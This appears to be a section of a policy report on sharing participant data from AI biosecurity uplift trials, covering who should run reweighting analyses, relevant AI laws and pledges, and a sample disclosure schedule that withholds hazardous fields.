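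Leaked medical records mainly harm the patients, but leaked records from an uplift trial could also help an attacker if they included conversation logs or descriptions of errors. The analysts' file should leave out those fields, and the panel that approves requests would need a biosecurity expert as well as a statistician.

The US Food and Drug Administration also normally receives patient-level data from the main trials of a new drug, and its statisticians can repeat the company's analysis before approval. AI developers don't face this check, so for most uplift trials a repository would provide the first independent analysts, rather than a second set as in medicine.

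There may also be too few analysts to justify a permanent platform. Medicine has thousands of researchers who reanalyse trials, but Vivli has received only about one request for every four studies it lists. An uplift trial might attract two or three requests. An existing repository could host the records instead, or an institute could answer requests by hand.

### Who should do the calculation

A developer can make a good case for running the analyses itself. Its staff know how they coded the survey answers and which participants lost access to a model for a day. They could answer a request within hours, early enough to influence a release. The records would stay with the developer, which matters if the consent form promised volunteers that nobody else would see them. The developer could also use hazardous details, such as the exact stage names, without showing them to the analyst. If the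 result for a requested population depended on five participants, its staff could warn the analyst before anyone quoted it.

These are reasons for the developer to run the calculations, but not for it to choose which ones to run. In the 200-person trial, a developer who assumes that 40% of attackers have laboratory experience gets an uplift of 13 points, and an outsider who assumes 60% gets 17. Under the earlier 15-point threshold for adding safeguards, they would reach opposite decisions, although both calculated correctly. If only the developer can run the calculations, it might never publish the 17-point figure.

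A company could also reweight the trial results to ten populations and report only the three most reassuring results. McCaslin and colleagues describe similar behaviour in ordinary capability tests, where companies have tried several variants of a model on a benchmark or compared their model's scores with competitors' outdated ones. They warn that these practices may spread to safety testing.

Even honest teams make mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code. In another project it cites, 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate. The 34% figure is more worrying for uplift trials because a safety threshold depends on the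 size of the effect. The guidelines say that stronger causal claims need more verification, including confirmation by an independent party that the code runs and produces the reported results.

An analyst can catch some errors without seeing the records. If the developer reports 10 points for one population and 28 for another, an even mixture of the two must give 19. The trial's own mix of participants must give the published headline result, which is 9 points in the 200-person trial. These checks reveal nothing more about participants, because the earlier answers already imply the new ones. They would expose a single altered answer but not a mistake that affects every answer consistently, such as counting dropouts as failures in only one arm.

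A government institute has no product to sell, and it can handle sensitive details. But it depends on developers' cooperation unless a law gives it access, and it may not be free to publish what it finds. Another option is an arrangement like YODA, which Johnson & Johnson funds but where Yale's reviewers decide who gets access. Under the AI guidelines, teams should disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing, including free use of the model. A reweighting service should do the same. Paskov and colleagues caution that access arrangements that depend on developers may be hard to negotiate and sustain.

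In a reasonable division of work, outsiders would choose and register the populations, and the developer would run public code on the records. The developer would publish every result and every refusal, and an independent statistician with access to the records would rerun some of the calculations. This is slower than letting the developer do everything, but a rerun could take days rather than the months a repository takes.

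### What the law requires

None of the main laws on frontier AI appears to give outside analysts a right to participant data. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Its voluntary code of practice lists human uplift studies as one way to do so and asks developers to send a detailed report to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also demand further information, which could in principle include trial records. These provisions help the Commission check a developer's claims, but the public receives at most a summary.

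California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far third parties were involved. They can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. The summaries don't have to include any participant covariates. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates similar duties. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure, but replicating an uplift trial means recruiting new volunteers, not reanalysing the original results.

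Illinois' SB 315 concerns independent audits. An auditor verifying an uplift figure might need the trial's records, but the auditor's access wouldn't entitle anyone else to see them or to request an estimate for another population.

The newest promises of outside access are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. Such evaluators would be well placed to reweight a trial because they would already be working inside the company. Their agreements with the companies would determine whether they could see participant records, choose their own target populations and publish the results.

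These laws and pledges concern developers, but a nonprofit ran the Active Site trial. For trials like that one, a funder could do more than any of these laws by making a cell table a condition of the grant.

### A sample disclosure schedule

A team could settle most of these questions before recruitment by listing each data field and how the team will release it. The schedule below is an example for a laboratory trial with about 150 participants. No institution has adopted it, and a trial that used dangerous materials would need a stricter version.

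| Field | Release | Contested? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of covariates, cells and outcomes | Public | No |
| Analysis code | Public | No |
| Number of participants by one characteristic at a time | Public | No |
| Cell table with small cells merged | Public | Yes |
| Unmerged cell table | Controlled access | Yes |
| Participant-level records without names | Controlled access | Yes |
| Results by age, sex and ethnicity | Controlled access | No |
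| Pass/fail patterns across stages | Public for the whole sequence, otherwise controlled access | Yes |
| Stage names | Broad labels public, exact names under controlled access | Yes |
| Model versions, and whether safeguards were on | Public | No |
| Methods of getting past safeguards | Withheld | No |
| Descriptions of errors and how to fix them | Withheld | Yes |
| Conversation logs | Withheld, except for samples shown to an independent expert | Yes |
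| Task materials | Public if harmless, otherwise withheld | Yes |
| Key that links records to names | Withheld | No |
| Registered target populations, answers and refusals | Public | No |

The row on participant-level records is the most contested. The guidelines for AI trials recommend depositing de-identified records publicly, which would let analysts run every reanalysis in this reference without applying for access. A public deposit is sensible for a trial of office software with thousands of users. But removing names offers little protection to 153 volunteers who spent eight weeks together, so controlled access seems the better default for their records.

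Someone worried about attackers might withhold even the merged cell table of a large trial, while someone worried about selective reporting would want the unmerged table published. A team could ask the few highly experienced participants for permission to publish their cell.

The rows on stages and task materials depend on what is already public, and broad labels would come too late for the Active Site trial. Under the guidelines, teams would also share all instructions, scoring rules and prompts. Sharing these is harmless for many tasks but not for a realistic attack plan.

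Researchers who want to understand how AI helps people, such as the Los Alamos team, will object most to the rows on errors and logs. A log can show whether someone failed because the model was wrong or because they ignored it. A trial team could share both fields with a few biosecurity specialists under a separate agreement, without delaying the release of the cell table.
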